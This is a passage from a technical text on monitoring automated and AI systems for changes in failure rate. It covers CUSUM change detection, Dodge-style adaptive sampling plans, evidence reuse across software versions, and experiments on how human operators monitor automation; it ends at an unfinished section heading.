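After a sudden jump, an average over 730 checks takes 730 checks to forget the old rate. Engineers use *change detection* instead, which means deciding from a sequence of observations that the process behind them has changed. The best-known procedure is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. It keeps a running sum of the evidence that the failure rate has gone up from p₀ to p₁:

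1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After a check that finds a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀).
3. After a check that finds none, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a small negative number.
4. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. If the sum reaches a threshold b, raise an alarm.

Without the reset, a year of good results would build up a large negative sum, and a later run of failures would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

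In a test for a rise from 1% to 2%, each failure adds 0.69 to the sum and each correct output subtracts 0.010, so about 68 correct outputs cancel one failure. At 1%, failures come about 100 checks apart and the sum keeps returning to zero, but it climbs when the rate reaches 2% and they come about 50 apart. In a test for a rise from 1% to 10%, each failure adds 2.30 and each correct output subtracts 0.095. With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, three failures in a row raise the alarm, and so do four failures within 28 checks.

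The time to detection depends on how fast the sum climbs. After the change, it grows on average by

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

per check, a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the delay as approximately b/D. For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is 0.0039 and the delay is roughly 1,800 checks. For a rise from 1% to 10%, D is 0.144 and the delay is about 50.

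An operator who checks 5% of the outputs has to multiply these figures by 20. As before, the table assumes that a check takes 1 minute and a missed error loses 50 minutes. The last column shows the time lost before the alarm compared with checking every output as soon as the rate rises.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Checks until alarm | Outputs until alarm | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
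| 2% | 1,800 | 36,000 | none |
| 4% | 270 | 5,400 | 85 hours |
| 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 60 hours |
| 20% | 16 | 320 | 45 hours |

The rise to 2% takes longest to detect but causes no extra loss, because 2% is exactly the threshold. Larger rises do more damage per output but are detected much sooner. In this example the worst case is a moderate rise, to 3% or 4%, which is well above the threshold and still hard to detect.

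The delays depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that with a threshold of b, the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least e^b, so a threshold of ln 1000 (about 6.9) guarantees an average of at least 1,000. The true average can be much higher, and for the rise from 1% to 2% it is more than 300,000 checks. Lowering the threshold to about 3.4 would cut the delay to about 700 checks and still leave an average of some 10,000 checks between false alarms, or 200 days at 50 checks a day.

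Veeravalli and Banerjee report that George Moustakides proved no procedure with as few false alarms as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the failure rates before and after the change are known and the outcomes are independent. To notice a change sooner, the operator has to accept more false alarms, make more checks, or vary the checking rate as results come in.

Small changes take many more checks to detect, because the delay grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 6,300 checks, three and a half times as many as a rise to 2%. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports the same relation for software that sends each request to one of several companies hosting the same language models. The software approves a provider whose recent accuracy is within 8 percentage points of the best, then uses CUSUM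 to detect whether that provider gets worse. Each comparison requires at least 12 labelled answers. For a provider that is right 90% of the time, 12 answers leave a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the later monitoring has to make up for a weak entry test.

### When the assumptions fail

The operator seldom knows the new failure rate in advance. If the rate rises to 10%, a CUSUM designed for a rise to 2% would still detect the change, in about 115 checks instead of the 50 needed by one designed for 10%. Designing for too large a rise is a much worse mistake. In a CUSUM designed for 10%, the sum tends to fall back to zero at any rate below about 4%, so a rise to 3% may go unnoticed for a very long time. It is safer to design for the smallest change that would matter. Another method estimates the new rate from the data for every possible starting point of the change. When false alarms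 have to be very rare, it is nearly as fast as a CUSUM designed for the actual new rate, but it requires much more calculation and a record of past results.

A poor estimate of the old rate can also look like a change in the system. If the operator believes the rate is 1% but it has always been 1.5%, the CUSUM for detecting a rise to 2% will eventually sound an alarm even though nothing has changed.

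A new problem may also affect only some of the inputs. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM that compares a classifier's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, and notes that it may take longer to react when an unfamiliar kind of object appears only occasionally. Suppose a new type of invoice makes up 10% of the total and has a failure rate of 11%, while the others stay at 1%. The overall rate rises to 2%, and the alarm takes about 1,800 checks to go off. If the operator keeps a separate sum for the new type, the alarm needs only about 40 checks of those invoices, which is about how many a random sample of 400 contains.

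Late labels add directly to the delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health classifier that gradually got worse while handling 300 cases a day. An alarm based on a 5% drop in precision went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never went off when they were a month late. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so the second result mostly reflects when it ended. But a hospital that waits a year for outcomes would learn of such a decline at least a year late.

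All these calculations treat the checks as independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls this assumption "only approximate, at best" for a self-driving car, where one decision follows another within a fraction of a second. Similarly, if invoices arrive in batches of ten with the same layout, and the program reads either all or none of a batch correctly, 3,000 checks contain only 300 independent results. If no check finds a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1% instead of 0.1%.

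Salako and Muhammad also found that counting failures without distinguishing their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret the records cautiously. For instance, a car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. An operator who records both simply as "wrong" may later be unable to tell whether the more harmful kind has become more common.

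### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

If the operator has to restart the count of checks after every version update, it may never be able to demonstrate a failure rate of 0.1%. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post about self-driving cars, points out that new revisions arrive long before any single version has driven far enough to show that it is safe. It argues that tests of the previous version still matter because the old and new versions are so similar.

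Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such similarity helps in assessing reliability. They consider an old system A and a new system B that do the same job in the same environment, each with an unknown probability of failing when called upon. The assessor is c × 100% confident that B is no worse than A. B has passed all n of its tests, which are independent of one another and representative of real use.

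A normal Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior for both failure rates together, which few people could justify. Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor for only a few beliefs. They consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the one that gives the highest expected failure rate for B. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

If A is known to fail 0.1% of the time and the assessor is 90% confident that B is no worse, the worst expected failure rate for B before any tests is 10.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance that B is worse, because in the worst case B would then fail every time. A few tests remove that possibility. The table assumes 90% confidence that B is no worse than A and 99% confidence that A's failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the last column, the assessor also gives a 50% chance that A never fails.

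| Tests of B without a failure | Worst expected failure rate of B | With a 50% chance that A is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

In the middle column, no number of tests can bring the figure below 0.1%, because the stated beliefs allow both A and B to fail at exactly 0.1%, and a system with that failure rate can pass any finite number of tests. This limit disappears if A might be perfect. That may be a reasonable belief about a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but hardly about a language model.

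Littlewood and colleagues prove that using what is known about an old system, A, as the prior for a new system, B, is optimistic even if B is certainly no worse than A. Suppose A's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. If B has the same two possibilities, 1,000 clean tests of B practically rule out 1%, and its expected failure rate becomes 0.01%. Now suppose that B's rate is only 0.1% wherever A's is 1%. B is now the better system, but with a failure rate of 0.1% it would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Its expected failure rate after passing them is therefore 0.036%, more than three times as high.

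Using evidence from an old system can increase the number of tests a new one needs. In one example, with 90% confidence that the new system was no worse than the old, Littlewood and colleagues needed 100,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of 0.0114%. A standard calculation that ignores the old system needs 40,394, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first concerns a worst-case average and the second a 99% upper bound. With complete confidence that the new system was no worse, 100,000 tests supported a rate of 0.0026%, for which the standard calculation needs 175,000. The old record therefore helps little without strong reasons to trust the replacement. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations and knew of no case in which an assessor had put a figure on that trust.

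*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand winter situations without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Updates may well be harder because, unlike a change of season, they can alter the car's own faults.

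The main argument for restarting the checks from zero after a machine-learning system is updated is that a new model may change its answers anywhere, whereas repairing an error in an ordinary program usually leaves most of the code alone. In Sheng and Lu's tests, newer models lost many of the old correct answers even when accuracy rose, and Yu and colleagues found that one update helped under one set of instructions and hurt under another. Operators therefore need evidence that the new version is no worse on their own task, and usually only checks on that task can provide it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly requires extensive testing to set the threshold for safeguards that rely on a neural network's learned confidence score, and requires that testing to be repeated after any change in the model.

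The number of checks an operator needs when starting from zero depends on the failure rate above which checking is worthwhile. If that threshold is 2%, about 150 clean checks are enough to put the upper bound on the failure rate below it, which takes three days at 50 checks a day. An operator can do that after every release and has little reason to rely on the old version's record. If the threshold is 0.1%, the same approach takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 60 days, which is longer than some versions last.

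The correct answers recorded in earlier checks often remain valid after a new version makes the old failure rate out of date. An operator who has checked 3,000 invoices can run them through the new version and compare the answers automatically. If all 3,000 are right, the operator has an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate within hours. The bound applies only to invoices like the old ones, and it is too optimistic if the developer used those invoices in training. The method doesn't work for tasks such as drafting letters, where a person has to judge each new answer. For invoices, the operator could rerun the old cases on the day of the release and spend the next three days checking 150 new ones, to see whether the failure rate on current work is also below 2%.

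## Rules that raise and lower the checking rate

After checking 150 outputs of a new version without finding an error, an operator can reasonably stop checking every output, but one who stops checking altogether will not notice if the failure rate rises later. A natural compromise is to check a smaller share of outputs while they are good and a larger share once one turns out to be wrong. Factory inspectors have used rules of this kind since the 1940s.

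### Dodge's plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods made one after another on a belt. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from the same laboratories, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then check only one item in k. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

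Here k is a count, not the hourly cost of a fault. The items could also be invoices that a program has read, with isolated errors as the defects. The inspector replaces every defect found with a good item, so defects reach the customer only in items that nobody checked.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a review of such plans, gives the share of items that an inspector ends up checking if the failure rate p is constant. Step 1 lasts an average of (1 − (1 − p)^i)/(p(1 − p)^i) items. Step 2 lasts k/p items, because it takes an average of 1/p checks to find a defect and only one item in k gets a check. Dividing the number of checked items by the number of all items gives

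share checked = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i), where f = 1/k

The table shows the result for i = 100 and k = 10. The last two columns use the earlier figures of 1 minute for a check and 50 minutes for a missed error.

| Constant failure rate | Share checked | Undetected errors, as a share of all outputs | Minutes lost per output | Minutes lost under the best fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
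| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 87% | 0.53% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 10% | nearly all | almost none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Undetected errors never exceed about 1.1% of outputs, a peak they reach when the failure rate is about 2.1%. When the failure rate is low, there are few errors to miss, and when it is high, the operator checks almost everything. Dodge could therefore promise a limit on undetected defects without knowing how many defects the factory was producing.

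At a known and constant failure rate, the plan never does better than the better of checking everything and checking nothing, but the operator doesn't have to know the rate to use it. For any constant rate, the plan loses at most about 0.16 minutes per output more than the best policy. An operator who never checks loses 4 minutes more per output if the rate is 10%, and one who always checks wastes half a minute per output if it is 1%. Hryniewicz reports that other statisticians have chosen i and k to keep the largest such excess as small as possible.

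### When the failure rate changes at a bad moment

Dodge assumed that every item had the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, call such a process "in statistical control". Without this assumption, the 1.1% limit no longer holds.

The limit that replaces it comes from the number of errors that slip through in step 2. Each error has a 1/k chance of being checked, so on average k − 1 errors go through before the operator catches one. This number doesn't depend on the failure rate. If k is 10, the nine undetected errors are spread over about a thousand outputs when one output in a hundred is wrong, and over about ten when every output is wrong.

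The average share of undetected errors is therefore highest when each round of the plan is as short as possible. This happens if all outputs are good during step 1, so that it ends after exactly i outputs, and all outputs are wrong as soon as step 2 begins, so that it ends after k outputs on average. Each round then has i + k outputs and k − 1 undetected errors:

limit = (k − 1)/(k + i)

For k = 10 and i = 100, this is 9/110, or 8.2%, more than seven times the limit for constant quality. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit when quality varies, though not the one Dodge specified. The formula Hryniewicz quotes from Lieberman's paper matches the one derived here.

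The rate reaches 8.2% only if failures jump each time the operator relaxes and fall each time the operator returns to full checking. White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, calculated such limits for many plans by treating Nature as a decision maker free to submit defects at any time. Hryniewicz calls this opponent an omniscient "evil demon" and notes that critics find the conditions hardly realistic. Defects from a worn bearing don't depend on which step the inspector has reached, but defects from a supplier who knows the step might. A single badly timed jump can also happen by chance. For example, an operator may check a new version closely for some weeks, then relax just as the developer releases the next one.

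A more realistic calculation, which Hryniewicz takes from a 1964 paper by Frederick Hillier, assumes that the failure rate is acceptable for a long time and then jumps once. For the plan with i = 100 and k = 10, the jump lets through at most about 8.4 more errors than the 1.1% limit would allow. At the usual time lost per error, that is at most about seven hours.

The operator can lower the 8.2% limit by requiring a longer run of good outputs. With i = 500, it falls to 1.8%. But runs of 500 are rare even when a system is working well, and at a constant failure rate of 1% the operator would have to check 94% of outputs. Choosing a smaller k is less drastic. With k = 5 and i = 100, the limit is 3.8% and the operator checks 41% of outputs at a failure rate of 1%.

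### Switching rules in practice

A practical drawback of Dodge's plan is that a single error sends the operator back to full checking. At a constant failure rate of 1%, step 2 lasts 1,000 outputs on average and the following step 1 lasts 173. So about once every 1,200 outputs, the operator has to drop other work and check well over a hundred outputs in a row, even though the system has not changed. Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point.

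Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed two remedies in 1951. In the first, the inspector keeps sampling after a defect and returns to full inspection only if another turns up within a set number of checks, usually i. At a failure rate of 0.5% and with i = 100, six in ten defects are not followed by another within 100 checks. This rule tolerates chance errors but reacts more slowly to a sudden decline in quality, so in the second remedy the inspector also checks the next four items after a defect. Those four checks will find at least one more defect 94% of the time if half the items have become defective, but only 34% of the time if a tenth have.

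The US military standard MIL-STD-1235C, last revised in 1988, contains the original plan and variants. It allows sampling rates from one item in two to one in 200 and limits how long full inspection may go on. If the inspector reaches that limit without a long enough run of good items, inspection stops and somebody has to correct the process. This rule would make sense for software too, because an operator who has to check every output indefinitely may be better off doing the work by hand.

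Inspectors who receive goods in lots switch in a similar way. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, they move from normal to tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and back to normal when five in a row pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting goods until the supplier has improved. After a long good record, they may take smaller samples until a lot fails.

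Hryniewicz calls the military standard obsolete and would base a new one on cumulative sums. One such plan, by Patrick Bourke, uses one sum to decide when to leave full inspection and another to decide when to return. For the same limit on undetected defects, it switches back and forth much less often than Dodge's plan, because its switches depend on how close together the defects came rather than on each single defect.

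### Skipping outputs after reassuring results

Dodge's plan protects customers from defects, whereas a CUSUM, the running sum of evidence described earlier, is a way of detecting that the failure rate has changed. In its usual form it uses every available observation. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, asked how to detect a change quickly when observations cost money and changes are rare. Their method, DE-CuSum, works as follows:

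1. After each check, update the sum as in an ordinary CUSUM, and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.
2. If the sum falls below zero, do not reset it. Skip the next outputs, and add a small fixed amount μ to the sum for each one skipped.
3. When the sum has climbed back to zero, start checking again.

Stronger evidence that nothing is wrong pushes the sum further below zero, which makes the pause longer. A smaller μ makes every pause longer.

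In the earlier test for a rise from 1% to 10%, each correct output subtracts 0.095 from the sum and each failure adds 2.30. If μ is 0.01 and the sum starts at zero, a correct output takes it to −0.095, and the operator skips the next ten outputs. The operator therefore checks one output in eleven until a check finds a failure. After a failure the sum is 2.30, and it takes 25 correct outputs in a row, all of them checked, to bring it below zero.

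With yes-or-no results, DE-CuSum is almost the same as Dodge's plan with i = 25 and k = 11. The main difference is that failures add up in DE-CuSum. After two failures in quick succession, the operator needs about 49 correct outputs before skipping any, and a few more failures set off the alarm. Dodge's plan counts only from the latest failure and has no alarm.

At a failure rate of 1%, the operator in this example checks about 12% of outputs. If the failure rate rises to 10%, an ordinary CUSUM that checks every output needs about 50 checks to raise the alarm. DE-CuSum needs about as many checks but also skips roughly 100 outputs, so its alarm comes after about 150 outputs. An operator who checks a random 12% throughout would need about 400 outputs. Under the usual assumptions about lost time, the unchecked outputs lose about 7 hours with DE-CuSum and 24 with random checking.

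Random skipping is slower because it ignores what the checks have found. Right after an error, when the next few outputs would be most informative, the operator still skips seven out of eight. DE-CuSum concentrates its checks in those moments. It also causes no more false alarms than a CUSUM that uses every output, because its sum is never higher than that CUSUM's.

Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated measurements whose average shifts by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Using only half the observations before the change added little to the detection delay, while using only a quarter added about six time steps. They also proved that the extra delay stays below a fixed number of steps however strict the limit on false alarms. Because a stricter limit lengthens all delays, the extra delay becomes a smaller share of the total.

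An operator who has some idea of how often changes happen can use a Bayesian version. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) describe a rule that tracks the probability that the change has already occurred. The operator raises the alarm when this probability is above a high threshold and skips observations when it is below a low one. While observations are skipped, the probability rises because a change may have happened. If each output has a 1% chance of being the one where the change happens, the probability takes 12 skipped outputs to rise from 10% to 20%.

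In their simulations, this rule needed up to 70% fewer observations before the change, while the average delay stayed within 10% of the delay without skipping. Its advantage over random skipping was large when changes were rare but shrank when they were frequent, because the probability then depended more on elapsed time than on the observations. Hryniewicz reports that Girshick and Rubin derived a quality control rule in 1952 with the same three options of letting an item pass, inspecting it or stopping the machine.

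All these calculations require the failure rate after the change, which the operator seldom knows. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, design their rule for the possible change that is hardest to detect. They prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no other rule has a shorter delay in the worst case. On public health data from the start of a pandemic, their rule did nearly as well as one that checked every observation. Their proofs assume measurements on a continuous scale, so they don't strictly cover results that are either right or wrong.

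As with an ordinary CUSUM, this means designing for the smallest rise that matters. If that is a rise to 2%, it takes 69 correct outputs instead of 25 to cancel out a failure, so the operator spends more time checking every output after each failure.

### Why the rate must never fall to zero

A rule that responds to the results of checks stops working when there are no checks. If a long run of good outputs brought the rate to zero, later errors could not raise it again, because nobody would find them.

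Very low rates have nearly the same effect. In 1955, Lieberman and Solomon extended Dodge's plan to several levels, to spare inspectors work when quality stays high. With the numbers used above, an operator who finds another 100 good outputs at a rate of one in ten would drop to one in a hundred, and after 100 more, to one in a thousand. At that level, an average of 999 errors go through before the operator finds the first, whatever the new failure rate. The operator then moves up only one level at a time, which lets through an average of at least 99 more errors at the next level and 9 at the one after. A tightened version returns to full checking at the first error, but this prevents only about a tenth of the missed errors, because the rest go through before the operator finds the first.

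With unlimited levels, even the tightened version ends up checking almost nothing at any constant failure rate below 2.3%. At such rates, the chance of finding 100 good outputs in a row is more than one in ten. Because each level lasts ten times as long as the one before, the operator moves up often enough that nearly all outputs eventually fall under the lowest checking rates. Three levels with rates of f, f/2 and f/4, as in the military standard, are much safer. If f is one in ten, the lowest rate is one in forty, and an average of 39 errors go through before a check finds one.

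DE-CuSum needs a limit for a similar reason. With measurements on a continuous scale, a single reading that strongly suggests no change can push the sum so far down that the next pause is very long. If the change happens at the start of that pause, it goes unnoticed until the pause ends. Banerjee and Veeravalli show that without a cap on the number of skipped observations, the worst-case delay is infinite. Their rule lets the sum fall no lower than −h, which limits each pause to about h/μ observations. When results are only right or wrong, each correct output subtracts the same small amount, so the pauses are short anyway.

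Later methods include such a minimum. Yi and Yang (2025), in *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses*, consider an inspector who has several production lines but can test only one item at a time, such as a health service with few test kits and many hospitals. Their rule sends most tests to the line with the strongest evidence of a change, but every line keeps a minimum probability of being tested next. In calculations for two lines, this rule detected a change more often than an equal split once the inspector had 20 or more tests. An operator who supervises several programs, or one program with several types of document, could divide checks in the same way.

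*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) adds a choice between better and worse checks. For example, an operator could review an output carefully, have a second program judge it, which takes less effort but is less reliable, or leave it unchecked. The operator starts with careful reviews and switches to the program when the sum falls below zero. If the program's results are also reassuring, all checking stops for a while, up to a maximum number of outputs in a row. The program then starts judging again, and careful reviews resume if its verdicts become worrying or after a set number of verdicts.

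### Checks after an update or another event

The rules so far apply only after a check finds an error, but sometimes there is a warning beforehand. For example, a developer announces an update, a device reports that it has lost a sensor, or an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar format. Waiting for errors would be wasteful in these cases because the event is reason enough to check.

After an update, the operator can check a burst of consecutive outputs. Suppose the normal checking rate is 5% and the failure rate has been 1%. If the update changed nothing, checking 150 outputs takes 150 minutes and saves 75 by catching errors, a net loss of 75 minutes. If the update raised the failure rate to 10%, the burst will usually reveal it within about 50 outputs. At the normal checking rate, the alarm would take about 1,000 outputs, and the operator would lose about 60 hours to the delay. The burst is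 therefore worthwhile if the chance that the update did such harm is greater than about one in fifty. Few operators could be confident that the chance is smaller, because in tests new versions have given wrong answers to many questions that earlier versions answered correctly.

This agrees with an earlier result by Hryniewicz for a process that runs in long segments, each with its own failure rate. The best version of Dodge's plan then has a very large i and a very small sampling rate. The operator checks at the start of each segment to find out whether checking is worthwhile, and then has little reason to continue. Software that changes only at announced updates would fit this description quite well. Tests that detect undisclosed changes to a model can also trigger a burst of checking, and at one or two alarms per year for each service, the extra checks cost very little.

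A change of mode often requires one good check instead of many. On the Royal Majesty, the letters "DR" on the GPS receiver could have prompted the crew to compare its position with the Loran position, and to keep comparing them until the letters disappeared. But such a signal only helps if it reaches someone who knows which check to make.

Besides adjusting the checking rate when inputs are unfamiliar, the operator can check any output whose input looks strange, if such outputs fail more than 2% of the time. If the same kind of strange input keeps arriving, the operator can keep a separate sum for it, as described earlier, and treat it like other inputs once enough checks have found no failures.

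Some laws also require new evidence after a change. When somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is, broadly, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker can avoid this by agreeing with the FDA in advance on a plan that describes the future changes and how the maker will test them.

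These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. They do not specify how many outputs a hospital should check after an update, and they leave out many changes that matter to a particular user. A planned update may need no new approval and still raise the failure rate on one ward. For the hospital, the announcement of any update is a better trigger for extra checking than the update's legal category.

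### The case for a fixed random sample

Many harmful changes, such as the idle-session fault in Anthropic's programming tool, come without warning. An operator who checks only after announced events will miss them. The simplest protection is to keep checking a fixed share of outputs, chosen at random, regardless of recent results.

A sample checked at a fixed rate gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but one checked under an adaptive rule needs correction. Suppose that 90% of outputs come from long periods with a failure rate of 0.5% and 10% from periods with a rate of 10%. The true average is 1.45%. Under Dodge's plan with i = 100 and k = 10, the operator checks about 15% of outputs in the good periods and nearly all in the bad ones. About 4.5% of the checked outputs would then be wrong, roughly three times the true average. A manager who compared this figure with last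 year's, from a fixed-rate sample, might conclude that the system had got much worse.

Random sampling at a fixed rate also requires no model of how the failure rate changes. The sample stays representative whether the failure rate jumps, drifts or rises only on certain days. DE-CuSum requires the failure rates before and after the change, and its Bayesian version also requires the frequency of changes. If these numbers are wrong, the operator may skip outputs at the wrong times.

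Random choice also makes the checks hard to anticipate. Hryniewicz lists three ways to check one item in k: taking every k-th item, picking one at random from each group of k, or giving each item a separate 1/k chance of being checked. Taking every tenth invoice is easy, but if a supplier sends ten invoices a day in the same order, the operator will always see the same kind. With one random pick from each group, anyone who sees the pick knows that the rest of the group won't be checked. Separate chances are the only one of the three methods in which past picks don't help predict the next one.

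A fixed sample measures errors but prevents few of them. An operator who checks 5% of outputs catches 5% of the errors, even on a day when half the outputs are wrong, unless the results lead to more checks. This is a good reason to combine a fixed minimum with the other rules.

How large should the minimum be? Suppose the failure rate is normally p₀ and jumps to p₁ about once every M outputs, and it takes m checks to notice. The operator checks a share s of the outputs. In normal times, each check costs c minus the p₀L it saves on average. After the jump, m/s outputs go by before the alarm, and each one left unchecked loses p₁L − c more than a check would have cost. For small s, the cost from one jump to the next is about

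sM(c − p₀L) + (m/s)(p₁L − c)

This has the same form as the cost of looking for persistent faults, and its minimum again involves a square root:

s = √(m(p₁L − c)/(M(c − p₀L)))

If the failure rate is normally 1%, jumps to 10% once per 100,000 outputs, and takes 50 checks to be noticed after a jump, the best share of outputs to check is 6.3%. If the jump happens once per million outputs, the best share is 2%. The best share falls slowly as changes become rarer, and reaches zero only if the failure rate never changes.

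Bursts of checks after announced updates leave fewer harmful jumps for the random sample to catch. If three-quarters of the harmful jumps come with an announced update and the burst catches them, only one jump in 400,000 outputs is left for the sample. The best share to check then falls from 6.3% to 3.2%, and the average loss falls from about 0.063 to 0.032 minutes per output, not counting the bursts. The operator can estimate p₀ from past checks, but M and p₁ will be rough guesses. These guesses are tolerable because, as with persistent faults, the square root reduces the effect of errors in them.

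An operator could have a program pick 3% of all outputs at random, including outputs that the operator would have checked anyway. The operator would also check 150 outputs after each announced update and every output with an unfamiliar input. When a check from the random sample finds an error, the operator would check the next 25 outputs and use a cumulative sum to decide whether to raise an alarm. The operator would not lower the 3% rate after a run of good results, however long.

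The operator should record which checks belong to the random sample and estimate the overall failure rate from those alone. If that discards too much information, the operator can instead use all the checks and weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection. An error in an output that had a 3% chance of being checked then counts as about 33 errors, and an error in an output that was certain to be checked counts as one. The weighting works only if every output had some chance of being checked, so an operator who exempts a trusted group of outputs cannot estimate how often that group fails.

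## How people respond when automation becomes more or less reliable

Few operators follow a written rule of this kind. Most go by their impression of how well the system is working, and adjust how much they check as that impression changes. Psychologists have run experiments in which automation gets better or worse without warning, but they have measured different things. Checking is what a person looks at or inspects. Detection is the share of failures the person notices, which also depends on luck and on how visible the failures are. Judged reliability is a person's estimate of how often the system is right. Acceptance is how often the person follows its advice. Trust is usually a rating of a statement such as "I can trust the automated system". A change in reliability can affect one of these without changing the others.

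### Steady and alternating automation

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), measured how well people detected malfunctions that the automation missed. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target with a joystick, managed the fuel and monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Automation normally dealt with the malfunctions, but the person had to step in when it failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant at a high or a low level for some people and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

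After about 20 minutes, a large difference emerged between the groups. People with alternating reliability detected 82% of the automation's failures, while people with constant reliability detected only 33%. This difference occurred only when people did all three tasks at once. When they only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very well, whether or not the reliability changed.

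Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated the experiment with 24 people, following the published description as closely as they could. Four gauges showed the state of the engines, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the automation corrected 14 (87.5%) and left two to the person. At low reliability, it corrected nine (56.25%) and left seven. Anyone who did not respond to a failure within ten seconds missed it, and the gauge then reset itself with no sign that there had been a failure.

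The average failure rate can't explain the 1993 result. Alternating automation averaged 4.5 failures per block, compared with two for constantly good automation and seven for constantly poor automation. If people checked according to the average failure rate, those with constantly poor automation should have checked at least as often as those with alternating automation, and detected at least as many failures. Instead, they detected far fewer, and did no better than people with constantly good automation.

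Suppose a person looks at the gauges every τ seconds, where τ is at least ten, and notices any failure visible at that moment. Because of the ten-second limit, they catch a share 10/τ of the failures. Looking twice as often catches twice as many failures and takes twice as much time, so if one look is worth the time it takes, the next one is too. The best plan is therefore to look every ten seconds or not at all, as an operator facing isolated errors should check everything or nothing. On the same assumptions, a detection rate of 82% corresponds to a look every 12 seconds and a rate of 33% to a look every 30 seconds. The alternating group came close to looking every ten seconds, while the others looked at a rate between the two plans. An intermediate rate could still be sensible if each extra look harms the steering more than the one before.

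### Why steady automation may get fewer looks

The alternating group's behavior has a rational explanation. Someone who has seen the automation get worse knows that it can happen again, so each check may catch a failure and also gives some information about the current failure rate. When the automation is steady, this information becomes less useful as the person learns the rate. The explanation fits people whose automation was constantly good well, but it fits those whose automation was constantly poor badly, because they had seven failures to catch in every block and therefore plenty of reason to keep checking.

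The other explanation is that when a display behaves the same way for a long time, people may gradually shift their attention to the joystick and the fuel without deciding to. Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) treats the decline in monitoring similarly, using a computer model of human performance. They note that operators monitor better if they get control back from time to time. Alternating reliability might have a comparable effect, because the less reliable blocks give people more to do.

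People did well when monitoring was their only task, which rules out simple boredom but fits both explanations. When nothing else needs attention, a rational person keeps checking because they give up almost nothing by doing so. Their attention also has no other task to drift to.

Poor monitoring can also hide the failures that would show a person they need to monitor more closely. With two failures per block, an attentive person sees one every five minutes. A person who catches only a third of them sees one every 15 minutes, and so has good reason to think the automation is three times as reliable as it is. This belief makes them less likely to check, and so less likely to discover that it is wrong. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman studied an extreme case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than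 early.

### Where people looked

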